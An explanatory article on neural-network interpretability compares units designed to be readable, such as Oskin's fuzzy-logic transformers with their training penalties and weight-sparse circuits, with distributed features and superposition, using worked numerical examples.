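# Reading a neural network on a single input: units built to be separable compared with distributed features

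## What does it mean to read a unit on a single input?

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, using millions or billions of numbers, called weights, set during training. People design the training procedure but do not choose what each weight does, so nobody can look up what the parts of a finished network are for. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Its researchers have long hoped that each small part of a network might stand for one recognisable thing, so that a person could look at the part's value on a given input and know what the network had detected there.

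Some researchers build or train networks so that a person can read individual units. In ordinary networks, reading individual units mostly fails because the information about any one thing is spread over many units, so a person has to recover it by other means.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Every layer adds to that list. Two kinds of block make these additions. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score, or logit, for each token that could come next.

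A feed-forward block breaks up into independent units, and Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, gives the arithmetic for one of them. Unit u has a read row w and a write column c, each as long as the residual stream. If z is the rescaled stream entering the block, the unit computes

a = φ(w · z)

where φ is a fixed nonlinear function, and then adds a × c to the stream. The number a is the unit's activation. It is large when z points the same way as the read row, so the read row settles what makes the unit fire (detection), while the write column settles what the unit adds once it has fired (writing). Attention splits up in the same way. It consists of several heads running side by side, and each channel of a head also comes down to one number multiplying one write column. "Unit" here covers both kinds. Oskin's main model is small, with twelve layers and a stream 768 numbers wide,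 and it still has 3,072 feed-forward units and 768 attention channels per layer. That makes about 46,000 units, each with its own activation at every token.

A unit can detect one thing and write another. For example, it could fire on an opening bracket and raise the score of a closing one. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore recommend describing both what causes a component to activate and what happens downstream when it does. A per-input reading gives this description for one input, stating what the unit means and does there. An audit is the larger job of finding, labelling and checking what a model's components do, on one input or many.

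### One thing per unit, or many

The simplest way to store a set of things in a network is to give each its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called this a local representation. In a distributed representation, by their definition, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. They granted that local representations are easier for the theorist, who can attach a name to each unit. They argued for distributed representations partly because these help a network generalise. If chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will also raise its estimate that gorillas do, because it uses the same connections for both. A network with one unit per animal would need an extra mechanism to do this.

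But "distributed" covers more than one arrangement. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, distinguishes them using an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, with objects in four colours and four shapes. A purely local code needs sixteen units, one for each combination. A second code has four units for colour and four for shape, so a green square turns on two of the eight. The object is distributed, but every unit still has a plain meaning. A third code gives each of the sixteen objects an arbitrary pattern over just four units, as four bits can encode sixteen numbers, so no unit means much by itself. Here, a distributed representation is one in which a single concept, such as "green", is spread over many units that also serve other concepts. A separable (or disentangled) unit is one built or trained to stand for one thing, independently of the others.

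*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to measure how often single units in image classifiers have a plain meaning when nobody has arranged for it. The researchers assembled images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent and measured how much those regions overlapped with each concept. They counted the unit as a detector of a concept if the overlap exceeded 4 percent of the combined area. Human raters then judged the labels for AlexNet, an early image classifier. Among the units in its last convolutional layer that people could interpret at all, the raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 percent of labels that humans had written.

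Bau and colleagues got their more important result by rotating the representation, replacing that layer's 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them. The next layer could undo the rotation, so no information was lost, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 percent. So the match between units and concepts isn't just a product of a determined observer's ability to find some meaning in any direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offer a reason for this in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, which distinguishes the unit axes from other directions and gives training some incentive to line concepts up with them.

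Network dissection, though, gives weak support for reading a unit on a single input. A 4 percent overlap is a lenient standard. The method uses only a unit's strongest activations, and when a unit matched several concepts, Bau and colleagues kept only the best match.

Units that match several unrelated things are common, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) calls them polysemantic. Brains have them too. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, describe the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", which responded to pictures of Aniston and of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. A unit may only seem polysemantic, however, because a network may use a coherent concept that people have no word for, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

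### Why superposition is something else

The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A layer's activations can be represented as a point in a space with one axis per unit. A feature is a direction in that space that researchers take to stand for one concept. An n-dimensional space has at most n directions that are all at right angles to one another, so if a layer stores more than n features, some of their directions must overlap.

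A unit can be polysemantic without any superposition, although people often treat the two terms as synonyms. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case. If two features lie along the axes of two units and we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, the first feature sets both units to about 0.71, and the second sets one to about −0.71 and the other to about 0.71. Both units now respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so rotating them back makes both units readable again with nothing lost. The definition of superposition that the paper adopts requires that the directions overlap, which no rotation can change, and that some decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

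Finding the right axes is enough to read a rotated code, but reading a code in superposition also requires some knowledge of which features tend to occur together.

### Three features in two dimensions

Three features in a plane show why. Point them as far apart as possible, at 120 degrees:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−1/2, √3/2)
- feature 3: (−1/2, −√3/2)

The layer's activation is the sum of the directions of the active features. The obvious way to read a feature is to take the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction. The table compares the results with those from a layer that has three separate units, one per feature.

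| Active features | Point in the plane | Projections on 1, 2, 3 | Three separate units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 only | (−1/2, √3/2) | −1/2, 1, −1/2 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Neither of the two units in the plane is useful on its own. The first, for example, is −1/2 both when feature 2 is active and when feature 3 is. The projections are more useful. When only feature 2 is active, its projection is 1 and the others are −1/2. A ReLU, a function common in neural networks that sets negative numbers to zero, then removes the interference. Shi and colleagues note that recovery is then exact, whatever the strength of the feature.

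When features 1 and 2 are both active, each reads 1/2, half its true strength. Only those two features are nonzero after the ReLU, so it still identifies the right ones. A reader who knew that at most two features were active could solve for the correct values. When all three are active, the vector is zero, just as it is for an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the same geometry with colours, where the three features are amounts of red, green and blue. A dark red of (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink of (1, 2/3, 2/3) land on the same point. If no colour may use more than two of the three components, each point again stands for only one colour, but salmon and white are excluded.

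Separate units avoid this problem, because each unit's value gives the value of its feature whatever the other units do. When three features share a plane, reading one always requires an assumption about the others. Giving these three features separate units takes only one more dimension, but a language model might need to represent a great many concepts. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a network that tolerates a little interference can hold far more features than it has units.

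Whether a network benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions depends on how rarely the features occur. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the networks kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the networks represented four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, they represented all five, arranged in a pentagon. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and the researchers said they did not know how much of this carried over to real networks.

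### Three questions about one unit

People who say they know what a unit "means" may be answering any of three questions, and the answers can come apart.

One question is what the unit responds to over all inputs, which for the neuron above is Aniston and Kudrow. Researchers usually try to work this out by collecting the inputs on which a unit is most active and looking for what they share. Sharkey and colleagues warn that the answer depends on which inputs are collected. In one experiment with the language model BERT, annotators assigned very different meanings to the same direction depending on which dataset the examples came from.

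Reading a unit on a single input means asking what its activity signals on that input. If a neuron responds to both Aniston and Kudrow and the photograph shows Kudrow, its activity presumably has to do with Kudrow, and its response to Aniston is irrelevant. A unit that responds to a confusing mix of things overall may thus have one clear meaning on a particular input. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) bases its per-input readings on the idea, from *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, that a direction with several meanings overall can have a single meaning within a region of activation space. However, anyone who reads a unit this way is partly reading the input, because the activation is just a number and it takes the photograph to settle which actress is meant.

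Reading a unit on a single input includes checking whether the output depended on that unit, because a unit can carry accurate information that nothing later in the network uses. Barez and colleagues say that a "blue" neuron should be strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and that changing its activation should also move the model's output towards or away from blue things.

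Two measurements help answer the third question. The first is the logit contribution, the signed amount a unit adds directly to a predicted token's score, or logit. Oskin calculates it by multiplying the unit's activation by the projection of its write column onto the direction that raises that token's logit. If the activation is 2 and the projection is 0.3, the contribution is 0.6. A negative contribution means the unit directly lowered the token's score.

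The second is ablation, which replaces the activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and reruns the rest of the model to see what changes. If the logit was 5.0 and falls to 4.6 with the unit at zero, the effect is 5.0 − 4.6 = 0.4. This differs from the same unit's logit contribution, as it often will, because the logit contribution covers only the direct path to the output, whereas ablation also includes the effect of later layers that use the unit's output. In this example, later layers compensated for a third of the direct contribution that was removed.

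A variant replaces the activation with one from a different input. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) did this with a transformer that classifies sounds in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. While the model processed a recording of rain, they replaced the output of its first feed-forward block with the output saved from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the classification flipped. This is strong evidence that the block mattered for this pair of recordings, though a whole block is much coarser than a unit.

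### Two routes to a readable network

One approach is to build the network so that its units are readable from the start. The designer can fix the concepts in advance and force the computation through them, as in the concept bottleneck models that Barez and colleagues describe, or can constrain only the form of the units and let training determine their content. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) takes the second option, with a layer whose units take values between 0 and 1 and compute things like "A and not B". Such a unit is selective if it varies with the input and is nearly always close to 0 or 1. A person can tell whether a selective unit is on, but it takes further evidence to show what the unit responds to. In January 2025 Sharkey and colleagues judged that many attempts to force readable activations had reduced performance and still failed to keep superposition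 out.

The other route leaves the network unchanged and recovers features from it afterwards. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It can be applied to models that nobody designed to be read, which includes almost every model in use. Sharkey and colleagues note, among other drawbacks, that the rewritten activations lose some of the original information and that the features depend on the data used to train the dictionary. Oskin objects to the extra layer of explanation itself, because a person has to understand the second model before trusting what it shows about the first. His alternative uses only the weights and activations of the ordinary network, without a dictionary.

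## How can a model be trained so that its units act as clear detectors?

Mark Oskin, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, published three papers in June and July 2026 on transformers whose units carry out simple logical operations. Each unit detects two things, A and B, and its outputs stand for "A and B" or "A and not B". Making the units readable also required training penalties that push each unit to behave like a switch, and then a further penalty to repair the damage the first ones did.

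The models have 125 million parameters and the same dimensions as Oskin's small model described earlier. Oskin trained most versions only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance. Each of those runs made a single pass (an epoch) over a collection of web text.

### Two detectors in one unit

An ordinary feed-forward unit in these models uses a nonlinear function called GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings most negative ones close to zero. Its activation has no upper limit and no fixed scale, so a value of 3 means little by itself. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* gives each unit two read rows instead of one. A sigmoid function then squeezes each result into the range between 0 and 1:

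A = σ(w_a · x) and B = σ(w_b · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

These two numbers are the unit's operands. Each is a degree of membership in a fuzzy set, meaning a set to which something can partly belong, so 0 means that a feature is absent and 1 that it is present. The unit multiplies them to get two outputs:

- A · B, or "A and B"
- A · (1 − B), or "A and not B"

If A is 0.9 and B is 0.2, the outputs are 0.18 and 0.72, so the unit mostly signals "A and not B". Each output has its own write column, which training can set to any values.

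The upper limit makes "not B" easy to express. B can't exceed 1, so 1 − B is large exactly when B is absent. This doesn't work for an unbounded activation, which has no maximum to subtract from.

Each double unit has two read rows and two write columns, which use as many weights as two ordinary units, so a layer of the same size holds 1,536 double units instead of 3,072 ordinary ones. A double unit is less flexible than two ordinary units because its two outputs always add up to A. It therefore supplies one free-standing feature and one product, while two ordinary units would supply two free-standing features.

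A double unit can also stop using its second operand. If B stays at 0.5 whatever the input, both outputs equal half of A and the unit works as a single detector. This seems to have happened often in the first model, which used a quarter of each feed-forward layer's budget for set operations and the rest for ordinary GELU units. In later layers, B averaged about 0.5. Even in the first layer, 221 of the 257 active units barely used B, and a search of the whole network found fewer than ten units that clearly used both operands. Fixing the formula that combines A and B therefore does not ensure that A and B detect anything.

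### Why the output has to stay free

*Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) extends the idea to attention. An attention head has one set of weights that determines which earlier positions it reads, and another that computes a list of numbers, called the value, at each position. The head averages the values over the positions it reads, and its output weights turn the average into an addition to the residual stream. A researcher can plot which positions a head reads, but the information it carries from them is much harder to interpret.

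Oskin tried two ways of bounding the value. A membership head passes each channel of the value through a sigmoid. A Boolean head splits the value into operands A and B and computes the same two products as the feed-forward units. Neither adds any weights or constrains the output weights.

He had first tried constraining the output, which seems more direct. He tied each head's output to the model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens, so that anyone could read off which tokens the head was promoting. The heads collapsed to constants. Raising the scores of common tokens such as "the" and lowering those of rare ones can improve a model's predictions without using the context. When a head's output maps directly onto token scores, one fixed vector can do this, and gradient descent finds it easily. The head's output can then be read as a list of common words, but the list is the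 same for every input.

Bounding the value and leaving the output unconstrained removes this shortcut and also changes how a person has to read the head. The meaning now lies in which channels are on and where the head found them, and the output weights may turn that into something with no obvious description in words.

### Two penalties and a test

Nothing about a sigmoid makes its values settle near 0 or 1. Without any penalty, Oskin found that only about half of the feed-forward operand values lay within 0.1 of either end. He therefore added two terms to the training loss, each summed over tokens and operands, where v is an operand's value:

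- sparsity: 0.001 × Σ |v|
- crispness: 0.003 × Σ v(1 − v)

The sparsity penalty pushes every value towards 0, so an operand stays off unless turning it on improves the predictions. In an ordinary layer this would achieve little, because training could halve an activation and double its write column, which would halve the penalty without changing what the layer computes. This rescaling doesn't work on a sigmoid, whose output approaches 0 only when its input is strongly negative.

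The crispness penalty pushes each value towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The penalty is 0.25 for a value of 0.5, 0.09 for a value of 0.9, and zero for a value of exactly 0 or 1.

Both penalties have to act on A and B separately. When Oskin applied the sparsity penalty to the products instead, the share of operand values near 0 or 1 rose only from 50 to 51 percent. Using both penalties on A and B can make the products too sparse, though, because a product is high only when both operands are. If two independent operands are each on for 10 percent of tokens, their product is on for 1 percent. In Boolean attention heads trained with both penalties, operands exceeded 0.9 less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 12 to 19 percent under the crispness penalty alone. Oskin recommends the crispness penalty alone for Boolean units and both penalties for membership heads, which have no product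 to make them sparse.

To count how many channels ended up as usable detectors, *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* sorts them by their values on text held out from training:

- A selective channel has more than half its values within 0.1 of 0 or 1, and a variance of at least 0.003.
- A constant channel also has more than half its values near 0 or 1, but its variance is below 0.003.
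- A fuzzy channel has half or more of its values in between.

This variance requirement is easier to meet than the word "selective" suggests. For example, a channel that is 0 on 51 percent of tokens and 0.11 on the rest meets it, even though its value never comes near 1. Its variance is 0.51 × 0.49 × 0.11², or about 0.00302.

The result also depends on whether the researcher tests the operands or their products. *Legible-by-Construction* tests the products in attention. With the sparsity penalty alone, 60 to 62 percent of Boolean channels there counted as selective, even though only about a third of the operand values were near 0 or 1. Multiplication makes it easier for a channel to pass, because two intermediate values of 0.3 have a product of 0.09, which counts as close to 0. The later paper tests the operands, so its percentages can't be compared with the earlier ones.

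### How the crispness penalty produces dead units

When Oskin applied the crispness penalty to the feed-forward operands of a model built entirely from Boolean units, only 2 percent of those operands were selective, and most were constants. The model also got worse at predicting text, and the share of selective operands in its attention heads fell from 27 to 20 percent, although the penalty was on the feed-forward layers.

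*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* explains the collapse with a short identity. Let μ be the average of v over many tokens. The variance of v is E[v²] − μ², where E means "the average of", so E[v²] equals var + μ². The average crispness penalty is therefore

E[v(1 − v)] = E[v] − E[v²] = μ − (var + μ²) = μ(1 − μ) − var

The table works this out for six imaginary operands.

| Behaviour of the operand | μ | μ(1 − μ) | Variance | Average penalty |
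|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on 30% of tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 on 30% of tokens, 0.05 on the rest | 0.32 | 0.2176 | 0.1701 | 0.0475 |
| Always 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0 | 0.0196 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

A perfect detector and a dead constant both have a penalty of zero. A real sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, so a useful detector can have a higher penalty than a constant. The detector in the fourth row, for example, has more than twice the penalty of the dead operand in the fifth. Only the prediction loss favours the live detector, and only to the extent that the detector improves predictions.

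The paper calls the crispness penalty a variance-minimiser, but the identity doesn't quite imply that. If the mean stays fixed, a lower penalty means a higher variance. The penalty can also fall when the mean moves to 0 or 1, where the variance must be zero.

Dead operands also tend to stay dead. The slope of a sigmoid with output v is v(1 − v), the same expression as the penalty, so lowering the penalty also shrinks the gradient that trains the operand. At v = 0.001, the slope is about 0.001, or 1/250 of its maximum.

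### A floor under the variance

The repair is a third penalty, which charges each channel for having too little variance:

0.003 × the average over channels of max(0, 1 − var / 0.003)

A channel whose output never varies receives the full penalty, one with a variance of 0.0015 receives half, and one with a variance at or above 0.003 receives none. The test for selective channels uses the same 0.003 threshold, so training now directly optimises half of the definition Oskin uses to score the result.

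A floor on variance penalizes rare detectors less than a floor on average activation would. A detector that is fully on for 1 percent of tokens and off otherwise has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. That is more than three times the threshold, so it incurs no penalty, whereas a rule requiring a higher average would force it to fire where it shouldn't. But on-off detectors that fire on fewer than about 0.3 percent of tokens are still penalized, and many things worth detecting in text occur less than once in a thousand tokens. A detector that fires once in a thousand tokens has a variance of about 0.001 and incurs two-thirds of the full penalty.

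With the floor in both kinds of block, the share of selective operands rose from 2 to 25 percent in feed-forward blocks and from 20 to 45 percent in attention blocks. Oskin applied the floor from the first training step because saturated operands recover so slowly that saturation is easier to prevent than to reverse.

He also tried the floor in one kind of block at a time. Each floor mainly helped the operands it applied to: 23 percent of feed-forward operands were selective with only the feed-forward floor, compared with 8 percent with only the attention floor. But either floor alone recovered most of the lost prediction quality, so a model can score well on prediction while half of its detectors are still dead.

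### Letting each unit choose how logical to be

The largest gain came from a learned gate. In the June model, Oskin had fixed how many units stayed as ordinary GELU units. He now gave every unit a number α between 0 and 1 that blends the set operator and GELU designs. At α = 1 the unit is a pure set operator, and at α = 0 it is a GELU unit computed from the first operand's read row. Every unit started with α at about 0.9, and an extra penalty for moving towards GELU grew during training.

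In this model, 78 percent of the feed-forward operands and 50 percent of the attention operands were selective. The table compares its scores with those of the other versions. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The LAMBADA benchmark tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage using its wider context.

| Version | Selective, feed-forward | Selective, attention | Perplexity on held-out text | Perplexity on LAMBADA |
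|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GELU model | – | – | 19.0 | 109 |
| Boolean, no feed-forward penalty | – | 27% | – | 153 |
| Crispness penalty | 2% | 20% | 23.2 | 240 |
| Crispness penalty and variance floor | 25% | 45% | 20.1 | 144 |
| Learned gate | 78% | 50% | – | 143 |

The 78 percent figure describes only the operands, and most units also contain some GELU. No unit reverted fully to GELU, but only about 20 percent had an α above 0.9, so knowing A and B does not account for everything a typical unit writes. When Oskin weighted units by the size of their write columns, set operators accounted for 87 percent of the total.

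The figure is also unstable. The variance of a typical near-binary channel was only three to five times the threshold, about the same as for an on-off detector that fires on roughly 1 to 1.5 percent of tokens. A small drift in variance can push many channels across the threshold at once, and the paper reports swings of tens of percentage points between checkpoints of the same run. The average share of a channel's values within 0.1 of 0 or 1 is a steadier measure, and it was about 90 percent. It can't replace the count, however, because a channel stuck at 0 or 1 would score 100 percent.

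### What the constraint costs in language quality

Oskin describes the legible models as equal in quality to ordinary ones, but the scores mostly support a slightly weaker claim. The first model, with its quarter share of set operations, had a perplexity of 19.11, close to the GELU model's 19.00. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, it scored 0.788 against 0.807. After a second epoch the gap was wider, with scores of 0.790 and 0.823. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* attributes this to the smaller number of free-standing features.

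Part of the weakness involved words that depend on an earlier word, as "nor" depends on "neither". The set operations cannot capture this dependence directly because they combine features at a single position. Oskin added units that keep a fading memory of a detector's value:

E_t = max(M_t, γ · E_(t−1))

Here M_t is the detector's value at the current token, and γ is a learned number that sets how quickly the memory fades. After training, the typical unit's memory halved in about 1.5 tokens. In the best version, these additions raised the BLiMP score to 0.810 after one epoch, matching the GELU model. After the second epoch the score was still 0.810, while the GELU model had reached 0.823.

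The heavily penalised models fall further behind on some measures. The learned-gate model predicted the last word of LAMBADA passages correctly 23.2 percent of the time, compared with 25.4 percent for the GELU model, and its LAMBADA perplexity was about 30 percent higher. In September 2026, Oskin trained the ordinary GELU model eight times, which made it clearer how much of this difference is chance. Three of those runs failed to reach normal quality. The other five had perplexities between 19.00 and 19.65 and LAMBADA accuracies between 24.8 and 27.4 percent. The learned-gate model's accuracy is below the accuracy range of those five runs, and the variance-floor model's perplexity of 20.1 is above their perplexity range, so a modest loss of quality seems more likely than none.

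### Why fully Boolean layers were hard to train

The June model kept most of its ordinary units because training broke down when the share of set operations was too high. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* varied that share with the number of weights fixed, using one run per setting. The models with 25 and 50 percent set operations completed their epoch of about 273,000 steps, though the 50 percent model's perplexity was 21.6. At 75 percent, training looked normal until it broke down at around step 136,000, and a fully Boolean model broke down after about 16,000 steps.

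When training broke down in the 75 percent model, perplexity on current batches jumped from 51 to 305 within 250 steps, while the running average that researchers usually watch rose only from 92 to 94. Limiting the size of each layer's output, or adding a linear path around the layer, delayed the failure but didn't prevent it. The paper tentatively suggests that about half of the operands had drifted into the flat ends of the sigmoid, where gradients are tiny and change sharply, so a stack of such layers could suddenly produce a destructive update.

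Later runs showed that the share of set operations was not the only factor. In *Legible-by-Construction*, a fully Boolean feed-forward layer diverged under both penalties but trained under the crispness penalty alone. In attention, models with six or twelve bounded membership heads per layer trained normally, but one with nine bounded heads and three ordinary ones diverged. Oskin found that most of the bounded channels in some layers of the failed model were stuck near 0 or 1, and that the three ordinary heads produced outputs 100 to 200 times as large as those of the bounded channels. He suggests that the ordinary heads had to carry everything the bounded ones could not. But he inspected the model about 14,000 steps after the trouble began, so some of what he saw may have resulted from the divergence.

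By September 2026, Oskin had found a way to avoid the instability in feed-forward layers. He added a training term that pushes each layer's state, decoded into token scores, to be at right angles to the final prediction in the first half of the network and to point in the same direction as it in the second half. He used this term to train a model with no GELU units eight times, and every run converged. Their perplexities, from 19.23 to 19.43, fell within the range of the successful GELU runs, as did most of their LAMBADA accuracies, which ran from 23.4 to 27.4 percent. He does not know why the term works.

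The same experiments cast some doubt on how much the logical structure adds. Oskin measured how well a unit's weights predicted which tokens would activate it. A layer with a single sigmoid per unit did about as well as one built from set operations, and removing the crispness penalty from the sigmoid layer made no difference. This measure differs from the selective test and does not capture how decisively a unit switches on, but the result suggests that a person can work out what activates a bounded unit without most of the techniques described above.

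### Making units independent of one another

A channel can pass the selective test and still duplicate its neighbours. In the learned-gate model, the average absolute correlation between pairs of operands was 0.51. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* links this correlation to reuse. If one "royalty" feature serves both "king" and "queen", it is active whenever either of them is, so it is correlated with both. Penalising correlation therefore also discourages the model from sharing concepts in this way.

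The decorrelation penalty is a weight times the average of R² over all pairs of different operands in a block, where R is the correlation between the two operands over the tokens in a batch. A pair with a correlation of 0.5 contributes 0.25 to the average, and a pair with a correlation of 0.1 contributes 0.01. Oskin retrained the learned-gate model once with each of several weights.

| Penalty weight | Average correlation | Readers per concept | Inputs per unit | Selective feed-forward operands |
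|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 20.8 | 2.2 | 78.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.11 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 71.2% |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 63.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 2.7 | 9.4 | 51.6% |
| 1 | 0.016 | 1.4 | 14.9 | 62.2% |

A concept's "readers" are the later units whose read rows align with its direction. Without the penalty, a concept had about 21 readers on average, and the most-read concept had up to 1,200. At the strongest setting, the average fell to 1.4 and the maximum to 46. Oskin also counted a unit's inputs, meaning how many pieces from a fixed list of tokens, earlier concepts and attention directions are needed to rebuild what the unit reads. That number rose from about 2 to 15, because units without shared concepts to draw on each have to build their own from many parts.

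The main benefit is easier editing. In the original model, changing one concept meant altering a group of typically 562 units that fired together, with side effects wherever other units used their output. In the decorrelated model, Oskin could make the change in a single unit, with side effects roughly a hundred times smaller. LAMBADA accuracy was 23.9 percent, compared with 23.2 percent in the original model, so the penalty did not visibly reduce quality.

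The trade-off is less attractive for someone who wants to interpret the units, because the share of selective operands fell at every setting and a unit with fifteen inputs takes longer to explain than one with two. The weakest penalty may be the better choice, since it cut the readers per concept by almost two-thirds and also left units with fewer inputs. Shared concepts may also help a model handle new combinations of familiar things, and Oskin did not test whether the decorrelated models were worse at this.

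## What other ways are there to build separable units?

Oskin made units readable by restricting the values they could take. Elhage and other researchers at Anthropic tried a milder restriction in 2022, the softmax linear unit, which multiplies each unit's input by its softmax. The softmax turns a layer's inputs into positive shares that add up to 1, with disproportionately large shares for the larger inputs. If four units have inputs of 4, 1, 1 and 1, their outputs are about 3.5, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. A strongly active unit therefore suppresses its neighbours, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many units. But the researchers warned that the change might make some features easier to read by hiding others. Their models needed an extra normalisation step to perform well, and that step could scale the suppressed values back up for later layers to use.

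Researchers have since built separable units by limiting the connections between units, adding a layer of labelled concepts, or splitting the units of an already trained network.

### Limiting a unit's connections

In an ordinary transformer, a unit's read row has a nonzero weight for almost every channel of the residual stream, so the unit can respond to any mixture of channels. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models in which nearly all the weights are zero, with only about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each unit can read from and write to only a few channels, so it can't easily combine many unrelated signals. Spreading a concept over many channels would also use up connections needed elsewhere.

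To enforce this, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They started with a dense model, in which any weight could be nonzero, and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights allowed, usually over the first half of training. The models also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point. Most had eight layers and a stream 2,048 numbers wide, and they were trained on Python code written by other language models.

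Gao and colleagues then tested whether single behaviours depended on small parts of a model. They wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable holds a set and "+=" if it holds a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task. A circuit's nodes are units, attention channels, and points where a block reads from or writes to one channel of the stream, and its edges are the nonzero weights between them. The search learns an on-off switch for each node and penalises every node left on. It ablates a node that is off by fixing its activation at the average over the training text.

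A circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15 on its task, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86 percent. On average, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Part of this difference arises because a dense model has a nonzero weight between nearly every pair of nodes that could be connected. But the sparse circuits also passed a second test, in which the researchers ablated only the circuit and performance on the task fell sharply.

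### How one circuit closes a string

A string in Python has to end with the same kind of quotation mark it began with. In one of the sparse models, the circuit that predicts the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to follow from start to finish.

It begins with two units in the first feed-forward block. One is a quote detector, which is positive on an opening quotation mark, whether single or double. The other is a quote-type classifier, which is positive on a double quotation mark and negative on a single one.

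An attention head in a later layer then carries the quote type to the end of the string. A head weights an earlier position by the product of two numbers, a query at the current token and a key at the earlier one. Here the query is a positive constant and the key comes from the quote detector, so the head reads mainly from the opening quotation mark. For example, if the product is 6 at that mark and 0 at 19 other positions, the mark gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + 19), or about 96 percent of the head's attention. The head copies a value that comes from the quote-type classifier, which raises the score of a closing double quotation mark if it is positive and a single one if it is negative.

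A person can read this circuit on a single input by looking at two numbers. The detector shows where the string opened, and the sign of the classifier shows which mark should close it.

The strength of an activation can matter as well as its sign. In another task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested in another. Gao and colleagues found that one attention channel detects opening brackets and that its head averages this signal over all the tokens so far. The average measures nesting depth, and a second head converts it into a yes-or-no signal for whether the list is nested.

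This method can confuse a long nested list with a short simple one. Suppose the detector is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. A simple list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens has an average of 0.1, but so does a nested list with two opening brackets in 20 tokens. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and the complete model did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is good evidence for the researchers' reading of the circuit, because it concerned inputs they had not used to find the circuit.

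The depth signal also shows that a readable unit can have more than two distinct levels. One node in this circuit has three, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Oskin's crispness penalty would discourage the middle level, although that level has a clear meaning.

### Whether the meaning holds outside the task

Gao and colleagues checked the string-closing nodes across all the training text and found that only some kept a single meaning. The others had a clear meaning in the task partly because every input there contained a string to close. A person reading one of those nodes on arbitrary code would first have to know that the code resembled the task's inputs.

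The edge counts give some idea of how much the circuit descriptions leave out. The string-closing circuit uses only nine of the 41 edges that connect its two central units and two central attention channels to the rest of the network. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 such edges, and parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. They thought this circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things, although much less than in dense models.

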